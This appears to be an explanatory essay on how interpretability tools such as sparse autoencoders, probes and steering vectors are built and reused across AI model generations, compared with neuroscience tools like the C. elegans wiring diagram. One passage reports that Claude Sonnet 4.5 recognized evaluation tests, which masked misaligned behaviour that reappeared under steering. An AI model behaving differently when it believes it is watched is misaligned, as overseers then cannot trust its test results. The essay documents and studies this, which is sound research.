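# Model turnover and the reuse of interpretability tools across AI models

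## What does it mean for an interpretability tool to pay back its cost?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, but it doesn't explain how the resulting model works. Researchers therefore build tools to read the network's internal workings, or to alter them and observe what changes. Building these tools takes labour and computing power, and the parts that require the most usually work only on the model they were made for. Since developers replace their models often, anyone who builds such a tool has to ask how much of it will still be useful on the next model.

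Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a collection of more than 400 feature dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of small language models that anyone can download. Each dictionary is a long list of patterns that occur inside the model, together with a way to check which of them are present as the model processes a given word. Making the collection took about 15 per cent as much computing power as training one of the Gemma 2 models. Google released Gemma 3 in 2025, but the dictionaries described Gemma 2. The team still had its training procedure, its code and whatever people had discovered with the dictionaries, which carried over to Gemma 3 to different degrees.

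### What the tools read and alter

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. When Gemma 2 processes the name "Michael Jordan", the token "Jordan" has a couple of thousand activations per layer, and the information that he played basketball is somewhere among them.

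Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so if an early layer adds the information that Jordan is an athlete, a later layer can use it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the technical report on the dictionaries, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it a natural place to attach a tool.

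The tools that take the fewest resources to build each handle one property. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, a probe trained on activations from a thousand sentences, half of them French, learns a weighting of the activation values that separates the French sentences from the rest. A steering direction is a vector d that researchers add to an activation vector x to change the model's behaviour, giving x + αd, where α is the strength. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's later collection for Gemma 3, includes an example of steering. The model's normal response disclaims any feelings or preferences, but with a set of pirate features switched on, the response gives plundering for treasure as its favourite activity.

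A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In practice, a neuron is active for many unrelated things, although researchers once hoped that each neuron would represent one feature. The suspected cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate these features without deciding beforehand which ones to look for.

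An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f in which nearly every entry is zero:

f = σ(Ex + b)

The decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all of which training sets, while σ is a function that zeroes every value below a threshold. Each column of D is a direction, and the matching entry of f gives the amount of that direction in x. Training minimizes

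‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The quantity ‖f‖₀ counts the active entries of f, so a larger λ forces a sparser description, usually at the price of a worse reconstruction.

Sparsity rests on the assumption that the model uses few of its many features at any moment. Google DeepMind gives the example of a text about omelettes, for which the model needs its feature for eggs but probably not the one for relativity. The SAE receives no labels, so researchers have to work out what each dictionary entry tracks by reading the passages that activate it. One entry for Gemma 2 responds to "hot cakes" and "knock their socks off", and apparently tracks idioms. Lieberum and colleagues call these entries latents and keep the word "feature" for whatever the model itself uses. The distinction is sensible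 because a latent need not match any feature of the model.

A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of an MLP from its input. The MLP is the sublayer in each transformer layer that processes every token position separately. An SAE can show that information about Texas is present after a layer, while a transcoder can help show which incoming information led the layer to add it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that transcoders suit the tracing of causes because the direct connections between their latents become linear once researchers hold fixed the model's pattern of attention (which token positions draw on which others).

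Researchers use activation patching to test whether an activation matters for an answer by swapping activations between two runs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran Gemma 2 on prompts about songs it had facts about and songs it did not. They copied activations from the "known" runs into the "unknown" ones and measured how far this moved the output toward that of the "known" runs. This located the components that fetch facts about a name and move them to the position where the model produces its answer.

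A circuit is a set of such components or features, together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". Clear examples like this one are selected, and the researchers report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

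### Four layers of a tool

The word "tool", when applied to Gemma Scope, covers four different things. The method is the general procedure for training an SAE on a model's activations. The software is the code that runs the procedure or displays the results. The trained instrument is the object that the method produces for one model, in this case a dictionary of numbers. The findings are the claims about how a model works that people reach by using the instrument.

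The method carried over to Gemma 3 with modest changes. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the earlier training procedure, including the learning rate and the three places in each layer where they attach an SAE. They adjusted the sparsity penalty to target a chosen number of active latents and adopted a newer training technique that, according to Google DeepMind, fixes certain flaws in the first collection.

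Some of the software did not need to be replaced. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an interactive guide to the Gemma 2 dictionaries, is still on a public website that now also offers newer tools such as Circuit Tracer and hosts the demonstration for Gemma 3.

The team did not reuse the Gemma 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 and trained new ones for all five model sizes. An encoder accepts vectors of one fixed length, so it may not fit a model of another width. Even when the widths match, the two models were trained separately, so a given direction may not mean the same thing in both. The old dictionaries work on Gemma 2 as well as they ever did, but they have lost value because researchers' interest has moved elsewhere.

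A trained tool can still work after a smaller change to the model, though. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant. They found one latent that is active on names the model has facts about, such as "Michael Jordan", and another that is active on names it does not recognize, such as "Michael Joordan". Both still worked in the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the smallest chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. It also produced a refusal to a question about a famous basketball player. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained their chat-model SAEs faster by starting from the base-model ones.

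The finding about names has the most support from other models. Ferrando and colleagues reproduced it in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries that another group had trained, although the effects were weaker than in the smallest Gemma model. Lindsey and colleagues then found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a different tool, a transcoder that spans many layers. One result did not carry over, as switching on the unknown-name features was apparently not enough to make Claude refuse a question about Michael Jordan. The tool and the strength of the intervention differed as well as the model, so it is hard to tell whether the discrepancy comes from the models or the experiments.

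### Spreading the cost

Amortization means spreading the one-off cost of a tool over all the models and questions it serves. Take a dictionary that costs 100 days of work, and compare a long useful life with one that ends early because a new model arrives (the numbers are invented):

100 days ÷ 20 questions = 5 days per question

100 days ÷ 4 questions = 25 days per question

Suppose each question would take ten days longer to answer without the dictionary. The dictionary then makes up for the 100 days spent on it at the tenth question. It saves a net 100 days if it is used for twenty questions, but loses 60 if it is used for only four.

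Turnover, the replacement of the models in use by newer ones, matters because it can limit how many questions a tool answers. But if making the tool work on the successor takes another 20 days (the porting cost), and the tool then answers 16 more questions, the total is 120 days for 20 questions, or six days each, which is still worthwhile.

The four layers spread their costs over different things. A trained instrument has to justify its cost on one model or its close relatives, so it needs to help answer many questions about that model, preferably for many people. This was one reason to release *Gemma Scope* publicly. Lieberum and colleagues write that the expense of training a full set of SAEs had limited research outside industry. The second collection made possible work such as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which examined what further training does to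 a model and could use dictionaries that somebody else had paid for. A method can recover its cost across every model it works on, and a finding is useful wherever it remains true. Probes and steering directions are cheap enough that a single use may justify them.

### Build tools, or answer questions?

Researchers disagree about how to divide their time between building general tools and using existing ones to answer questions about particular models. The disagreement became public in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built both Gemma Scope collections, explained a change in its approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now recommends starting from a concrete task on a current model, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new methods only if those fail.

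Its main example is an audit Anthropic carried out before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, in large part because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for this recognition, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the years of effort behind them. The DeepMind team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as the known-name latents, but it gave SAE research a lower priority because the benefits did not seem to justify the field's investment.

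In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. He argues that future systems will probably look very different from present ones, so researchers should prefer knowledge that applies beyond current models. Someone who knows why a technique works is more likely to predict which changes will break it. He compares having this understanding to opening a faulty program in a debugger instead of scattering print statements through it. As evidence of progress, he cites circuits that explain a behaviour with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. A well-known 2022 circuit for a task of similar complexity needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. The newer circuits come from models that his group trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, which Gao admits complicates the comparison. It also leaves open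 whether the approach will work on models that people use.

The two camps differ less than their labels suggest. The DeepMind team calls better methods a high priority, and it would treat a tool that takes a lot of resources to build as standard for anyone who already has one. It also thinks that most insights into today's models will not be directly useful later, and that the lasting contribution is usually learning which methods work. It values its own work on known and unknown names mainly for what it taught about methods. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different kind of general tool, an AI assistant that researchers train to predict and explain a model's behaviour from its activations. The assistant should improve with more data and computing power.

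Researchers still disagree about when to pursue generality. Gao would work on understanding before knowing which future model will need it. The DeepMind team first wants a task on which the simple methods have already failed, because it spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error and later found that it had learned little from those measures about what SAEs were good for.

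## Why have neuroscience tools stayed useful for decades?

Neuroscience tools can also take years to build, and some have been in use for decades. John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, and researchers are still drawing new conclusions from its revised versions. Biologists began to label living cells with a fluorescent jellyfish protein in 1994, and neuroscientists now insert other foreign genes to record and control neurons. The animals have hardly changed in that time, but this only partly explains why the tools have lasted, because some tools have also moved between species, and others were replaced by better ones within a species.

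### Mapping a worm

In the 1960s, the biologist Sydney Brenner wanted an animal whose whole nervous system was simple enough to describe. He chose *C. elegans*, a transparent worm one millimetre long whose adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. Synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, are too small for a light microscope, so his group cut worms into thousands of extremely thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from one photograph to the next.

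According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), White started in 1969 and tried to trace the neurons with a computer, but the room-sized machine had 64 kilobytes of memory and never worked well enough. He and Eileen Southgate, a technician, instead numbered the neurons on large paper prints with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. The finished diagram included about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically.

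No single series of slices covered a whole worm, so White and Southgate assembled the complete diagram from several animals. They could do this because, where two series overlapped, the cells and their connections were similar enough to match from one worm to another. This similarity also let other laboratories look up a neuron in the diagram and expect to find it in their own worms.

The diagram showed, for instance, a set of neurons just under the worm's outer layer whose internal structure suggested that they sensed touch. When Martin Chalfie and John Sulston killed those cells with a laser, the worms stopped responding to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. By 2015 the 1986 paper had more than 2,500 citations, and over 1,000 laboratories were working on *C. elegans*. If one in ten of those citations came from a study that depended on the diagram, which is only a guess, the 15 years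 spent on the diagram come to about three weeks per study. The labor per study was greater than that, because several people worked on the diagram during those years.

The diagram also needed repairs. When researchers later made neurons glow in living worms and compared the neurons' shapes with the diagram, they found a single tracing error. The list of connections was much less complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), a revision of the diagram, reports that a major gap had remained in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Earlier attempts at a whole diagram had assumed, without justification, that several neurons were representative of others. A later revision more than doubled the number of connections, from 2,990 to 6,334 by the count in *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks*. Researchers who had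 relied on an older version did not necessarily have to redo their work. *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization* (2020) reports substantially the same results on the older data as on the newest.

Researchers kept using the same photographs after the methods for reading them had changed. In the 1970s Donna Albertson marked up most of a set showing the tail of the male worm, but the map remained unfinished until Emmons and his colleagues scanned the photographs, completed the tracing with new software and published the result in 2012. Once they had the software, the work took two years. Researchers still reuse images of this kind. *Exploring neurodevelopment via spatiotemporal collation of anatomical networks with NeuroSC* (2025) describes a platform that brings together datasets earlier groups had published.

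### Mapping the next species

Researchers can't simply reuse one species' wiring diagram for another. In *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species*, Cook, Kalinski and colleagues (2025) mapped the brain of *Pristionchus pacificus*, a worm similar in size to *C. elegans* that preys on other worms. The two species diverged about 100 million years ago, earlier than humans and mice did, according to *Evolution of neuronal anatomy and circuitry in two highly divergent nematode species*. The researchers needed new slices and tracings from two animals.

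Researchers did not have to identify each head neuron in *P. pacificus* from scratch. Cell positions and the paths of the nerve fibres were so similar to those in *C. elegans* that the researchers could match the neurons one to one, apart from one pair that *P. pacificus* lacks. The connections matched less closely. About 96 per cent of the neurons had at least one connection that was present in every sample of one species and absent from every sample of the other, but such connections made up on average only 11 per cent of each neuron's connections in *C. elegans* and 5 per cent in *P. pacificus*.

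The neuron ASH shows how a finding from one species can hold only partly in another. In both *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus*, ASH senses harmful stimuli and makes the worm back away. In *C. elegans* it connects directly to the neurons that command backward movement, but *P. pacificus* lacks those direct connections, so the signal probably takes another route. A researcher who assumed that both species used the same circuit would have been right about what ASH does but wrong about how its signal produces the movement.

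Larger animals take far more work to map. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), which presented the wiring of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, has more than 70 authors. A wiring diagram takes a lot of work to make for each new species, and that work has been worthwhile mainly because so many people ask questions about the same few species.

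### Genes that work in many animals

Other neuroscience tools move between species more easily because they consist of genes. In 1989 Chalfie heard a seminar about green fluorescent protein (GFP), which comes from a jellyfish and gives off green light under blue or ultraviolet light. He realized it would be visible inside a transparent worm. Researchers attach the GFP gene to DNA that is active only in certain cells and put the combination into a worm. Those cells then glow in the living animal. Earlier ways of seeing which genes were active in a single cell were difficult and destructive. After Chalfie demonstrated the technique in 1994, biologists around the world asked him for the gene.

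Researchers have since made genes for proteins that show or control a neuron's activity. The GCaMP series, which dates from 2001, uses a modified GFP that brightens as calcium rises inside the cell, which happens when a neuron fires. Later versions are more sensitive. Optogenetics, which neuroscientists took up in the mid-2000s, uses light-sensitive proteins to switch neurons on or off. *C. elegans* neurons are so small that recording from them with electrodes remains difficult, and Emmons credits such genetic tools with the breakthrough in studying their activity. The tools also made the old wiring diagram more useful, because researchers could now watch the activity of neurons whose connections they had known for years.

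The jellyfish gene for GFP works in a worm because almost all living things translate DNA into protein by the same code. The protein glows whatever the cell's function is. For each new species, researchers still have to find DNA that switches the gene on in the right cells and a way to deliver it. In an opaque animal, they also have to get light in and out. This is all easier in worms, because they are transparent, researchers can inject the DNA, and the life cycle takes three and a half days. Macaques take years to mature, so breeding a line that carries a new gene is slow and expensive, and these tools have spread more slowly in primate research.

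Unlike GFP, an SAE's dictionary depends on the model it was trained on. The training procedure is a closer counterpart to GFP, because Google DeepMind could reuse it for Gemma 3.

Some findings about worms also hold for other animals because evolution has conserved many of the genes involved. In 1990 Ed Hedgecock and colleagues showed that three worm genes act together as a signalling system that organizes the nervous system. All animals have a version of it, and researchers studying the vertebrate spinal cord independently discovered one of the system's proteins. Similar anatomy can be just as helpful. *Ascaris*, a parasite of pigs about 100 times as large as *C. elegans*, has motor neurons that clearly correspond to those of the smaller worm, so physiologists used it for electrical measurements that were then impossible in *C. elegans*.

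### How stable is a species?

A species barely changes over a research career, and laboratories can breed animals of one strain for as long as they need them and share them with other laboratories. Brenner's group sent mutant worms and unpublished results to anyone interested, and a quarterly newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, circulated the latest findings. The International Brain Laboratory is a more recent version of this arrangement for mouse researchers. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference, describes how the project recruited laboratories around the world to run behavioural tasks with mice and put the brain recordings and videos in a public database.

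The animals vary more than this may suggest. Cook and colleagues compared ten *C. elegans* samples of different ages and had to allow for large variation in their synapses. Even among adults of the two species, two neurons that touched in every sample often had no synapse in some of them. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (2018) lists the nature of individuality among the questions that faster mapping should help answer. A composite diagram is good enough for identifying neurons and for many circuits, but it may be wrong about a particular connection in a particular worm.

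Tools also go out of date even when researchers keep studying the same species. Clicks of a computer mouse replaced coloured pens, and fluorescent labels replaced more destructive techniques. The 1986 diagram omits communication by neuropeptides, signalling molecules that neurons release and that can act at a distance without a synapse. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps this network separately. Researchers adopted these tools because they were better or showed something new. They could check each one against what they already knew about the worm, and keep whatever the old tools had got right.

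### Useful, but for what?

A tool can stay in use for decades without explaining much. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome* (Emmons, 2024) reports that the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneurons, which relay signals between other neurons, are still largely unknown. The connections in the worm's head are so dense that a signal could get from any neuron to nearly any other in a few steps, and no circuits stand out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends a range of neuroscience methods to people who study AI models, but it also cites the worm as a case in which a map of its neural connections alone did not explain behaviour.

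It is hard to tell how much of this is the fault of the tools, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on a system that engineers do understand, a simulation of the MOS 6502. This chip has 3,510 transistors and was used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They ran three games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated these as the chip's "behaviours". They had its complete wiring diagram and could record the state of every transistor.

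*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* first disabled a chip's transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three of the video games tested from starting, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need while it starts, so it would be naive to conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

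Other methods misled them in similar ways. A few transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. In a neuron this would look like tuning, a preference for a certain kind of stimulus. None of their five example transistors had a direct role in setting the brightness. A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns correctly recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

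Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs greatly from a processor, and that they recorded the chip only while the games were starting up. Simpler programs might have made the damage experiments more informative. Even so, the result challenges the expectation that more data will solve the problem, because they already had all the data. The simulation and the experiments required the wiring diagram, but the diagram did not explain how the chip worked.

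Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing the tools on artificial networks, which are closer to brains. Like brains, these networks combine weighted inputs across many simple units, and they learn their tasks in training. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which Lindsay considers an advantage. A researcher who already knows the answer may credit the tool with finding it.

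Lindsay proposes judging a tool by whether its results lead to a correct prediction. In her example, a network classifies handwritten digits despite visual noise, and an analysis method splits its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If the split is real, removing the noise components should improve the classification, so the researcher removes them and measures the accuracy. Lindsay would give the lowest grade to results that can't be interpreted, a higher grade to those that suggest an idea but no experiment, a still higher grade to those that suggest an experiment, and the top grade when the experiment confirms the idea. She also wants researchers to choose the tools and networks beforehand and report every result, including failures.

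This is a plan, and the results in her table of tools and networks are illustrations. Neuroscientists had for decades treated strong tuning in a neuron as a sign of its importance, but by then several studies of artificial networks had found that strong tuning mattered much less to performance than expected and was sometimes associated with worse performance. Measuring tuning had probably lasted partly because neuroscientists could once record from only one neuron at a time.

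### What easier access changes

In the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, describes the advantage that Lindsay wants to use. Olah says he knows little about neuroscience, but his own job seems to him much easier. He can record every neuron in an artificial network on millions of inputs, without measurement noise, and return to the same neurons the next day. He can also read the network's weights, while a biological wiring diagram usually leaves out the strengths of the connections. Researchers can also switch off any neuron or edit a single connection.

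Some networks also have far fewer distinct neurons to study than the brain does. An image classifier can reuse the same neuron at every position in the picture. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while Olah counts about 1,000 distinct ones in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, few enough for people to look at every one.

The last advantage Olah lists is that everyone can study the same individual network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and a colleague with another animal can only look for something similar. Olah and his collaborators all know that a certain numbered neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Once, when someone at another institution posted an image made with the network, Olah recognized the neurons by eye. This shared knowledge lasts only while people keep working on the same model,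 as biologists keep working on the same species. Researchers regain the other benefits of access with each new model if its developer lets them see the weights.

Easier access can therefore make up for faster turnover. Take a tool that costs 100 days to build, and suppose that ten models follow one another while it is in use (again with invented numbers):

5 days to port: 100 + 9 × 5 = 145 days

100 days to port: 100 + 9 × 100 = 1,000 days

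The tool would take 100 days if the species stayed the same. With the lower porting time, nine replacements add fewer than 50 days. A probe may well be this quick to port. A collection of dictionaries takes longer, because easy access to activations does little to reduce the work of training the dictionaries or working out what their entries mean. With the microprocessor, likewise, perfect access made each experiment easy but left most of the interpreting to do.

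Olah made a related case to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a computational and systems neuroscience conference in Lisbon. He asked the organizers not to post the talk online, but *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* gives an attendee's account of it. Olah urged the audience to help study language models, and argued that if researchers can't figure those out, they probably can't figure out the brain either. The attendee agreed that the models are easier to study, because researchers can freeze and reset them, but thought the talk had missed its audience. Many scientists who wanted to study intelligent systems in general have already moved to AI, and those who remain tend to care about brains and animals for their own sake. The attendee would still rather understand a worm. This lasting interest in the worm helps keep its wiring diagram valuable after 40 years,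 and few people have a similar attachment to a particular AI model such as Gemma 2.

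## How often are AI models replaced, and must the tools follow?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, ranks language models by an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By this ranking, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 came closest, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, so a researcher who always studied the leading model would have had to change subjects far more often than White, who spent 15 years on one worm's wiring diagram.

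### How long does a model last?

Few people who build interpretability tools need to track the leading model that closely. Some changes in the lead may mean little, because the scores are close and uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro within two weeks of one another. Their scores in Epoch AI's table are within one point of each other, but the uncertainty around each score spans about ten points. The lead also passes between companies, and an interpretability team at Anthropic mostly needs tools for Anthropic's own models.

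Each company's own releases are nearly as frequent, though. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and followed it with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by late April 2026, a new general-purpose version about every nine weeks. Anthropic released five successors to Claude Opus 4 in just over a year, or one every ten or eleven weeks. These counts may overstate how often a tool builder has to start again, because a company can make a new version by training an existing network further. The latents for known and unknown names showed that a dictionary can still work after that kind of change. Outsiders usually can't tell which versions of a commercial model are new networks. GPT-5.1 scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5, but similar scores don't establish whether the two share a network.

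A model can still have many users after better ones are released, so a discovery about its behaviour may be useful while it stays in service. How long it stays in service depends on how people use it. OpenAI offers its models in ChatGPT, its consumer app, and through an API, which lets programmers send requests to a model from their own software. The table gives the end-of-service dates OpenAI set for four models and the number of days from release to each date.

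| Model | Release | End in ChatGPT | Days | End in the API | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 497 | 11 December 2026 | 604 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 190 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 118 | 1 April 2027 | 504 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 174 | no date as of 1 December 2026 | |

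OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 after 21 months, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It removed GPT-5 the same day, after only six months. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT in October and that OpenAI had assured API customers they could keep using it. By late November, OpenAI had scheduled GPT-5.6 to leave ChatGPT on 23 December, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. OpenAI said it would generally retire models "two generations back" to free computing power for newer ones. Some users were unhappy, including one who considered GPT-5.6 the only model usable for cybersecurity research.

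The API is slower to change. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model in the API. After the shutdown, requests return an error, and customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day. A commercial model may therefore stay in the app for as little as four months but in other companies' software for well over a year. Developers have much less time to build a tool that protects ChatGPT users than one for programs that call the API.

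### The Gemma models and their dictionaries

Google's Gemma family changes more slowly than ChatGPT's models, and old Gemma models remain available after new ones are released because anyone can download the weights. The dates below show how quickly Google DeepMind released dictionaries for new Gemma models.

| Date | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2024 | Gemma 2 | |
| 31 July 2024 | Gemma Scope | 34 days after Gemma 2 |
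| 12 March 2025 | Gemma 3 | 224 days after Gemma Scope |
| 19 December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | 282 days after Gemma 3 |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 | 104 days after Gemma Scope 2 |

Gemma 2 was the newest model in the family for 258 days, and its dictionaries were available for 224 of them, or 87 per cent. Gemma 3 was the newest for 386 days, but its dictionaries were available for only the last 104, or 27 per cent. Two cases can't establish a trend. Google released the smallest Gemma 2 on the same day as the Gemma 2 dictionaries, and added the smallest Gemma 3 only in August 2025, so some of the Gemma 3 dictionaries could not have appeared much earlier. The Gemma 3 collection was also much larger, and the team had given SAE research a lower priority by the time the collection came out. Since the team works at Google, it presumably began work on Gemma 2 before the public could download the model.

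A delay of nine months would be a serious problem for a commercial model. GPT-5.5 had 174 days in ChatGPT between its release and its scheduled retirement. If a suite of dictionaries had followed it with the same delays as the two Gemma Scope collections, the time left for using them on the version in ChatGPT would have been:

Delay of 34 days: 174 − 34 = 140 days

Delay of 282 days: 174 − 282 = −108 days

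In the second case, the dictionaries would have arrived more than three months after the model had gone. They would still have been useful for the API, where GPT-5 stayed for 491 days. An audit before release leaves no time for such a delay. The steering direction that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suited such an audit because it needed only one pair of prompts.

David Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, made outside Google, provides a dictionary for Gemma 4. It is on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the Gemma Scope demonstrations. The dictionary has about 131,000 entries and covers the residual stream at layer 30 of the model with 31 billion weights. Chanin used the Matryoshka technique, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope 2. The technique trains nested parts of a dictionary to rebuild the activations, so that a small part has to work without the rest. An outsider was therefore able to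 apply the method to the new model, although one dictionary at one layer covers much less than a suite for every layer of several models.

Other groups have built suites for models they did not develop. *Llama Scope* (2024), by Zhengfu He, Wentao Shu and colleagues, is a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released about three months earlier. Meta had published the model's weights, which made the suite possible. Ferrando and colleagues used these dictionaries to check their finding about names. Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API, so outsiders can't make dictionaries for it.

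### What a suite costs

The first Gemma Scope took about 15 per cent of the computing power that Google had used to train Gemma 2 9B, the version with nine billion weights. Lieberum and colleagues also put it at over 20 per cent of the computing power for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. These two comparisons agree. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about eight trillion tokens:

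6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations

15 per cent of 4.3 × 10²³ ≈ 6.5 × 10²²

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and the suite for Gemma 2 took about 20 per cent of that, or 6.2 × 10²². A university group would struggle to pay for this much computation, but a large developer might hardly notice the expense. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a thousand times as many as the suite, though it labels this figure speculative. A suite for GPT-5 would take more computation than one for Gemma 2, because the model is larger and each activation takes more work to produce.

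Storage was the other large expense. To train an SAE, the team first ran Gemma 2 on a great deal of text and saved the activations. At one place in one layer of the 9B model, each token produces 3,584 numbers, and each number takes four bytes. For a typical run of eight billion tokens, this comes to

(8 × 10⁹) × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or 115 terabytes. The team saved activations at three places in each of the 42 layers, which makes roughly 14 petabytes for this model alone. The total for the project was about 20 pebibytes, or 22.5 petabytes. Lieberum and colleagues compare it to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

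Recomputing the activations whenever the team needed them would have cost more than saving them. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. Saved activations also let the team retrain a dictionary with a different sparsity setting without running Gemma 2 again. Several training jobs could read from the same server, so they shared the work of fetching the data from disk. Amortizing these expenses within a single project partly explains how the team could release more than 2,000 SAEs, counting all the sparsity settings.

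None of that stored data could be used for Gemma 3. For the second suite, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much, and trained over one trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the first. Most of the increase probably came from wider coverage, so it doesn't measure the work of porting the same tools to a new generation. The first suite had dictionaries for every layer of two models, and for only a few layers of the 27B model and of one chat model. The second covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million weights to 27 billion, and adds transcoders and tools for the chat versions. Even with experience from Gemma 2, the second suite was a large job, and the team put whatever effort it had saved into making the suite more ambitious.

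### One dictionary at a time

A researcher with a narrower question can use far less compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds when training a dictionary with 131,000 latents. Training one such dictionary on eight billion tokens, or about two million batches, would take roughly 24 hours if the data arrived fast enough.

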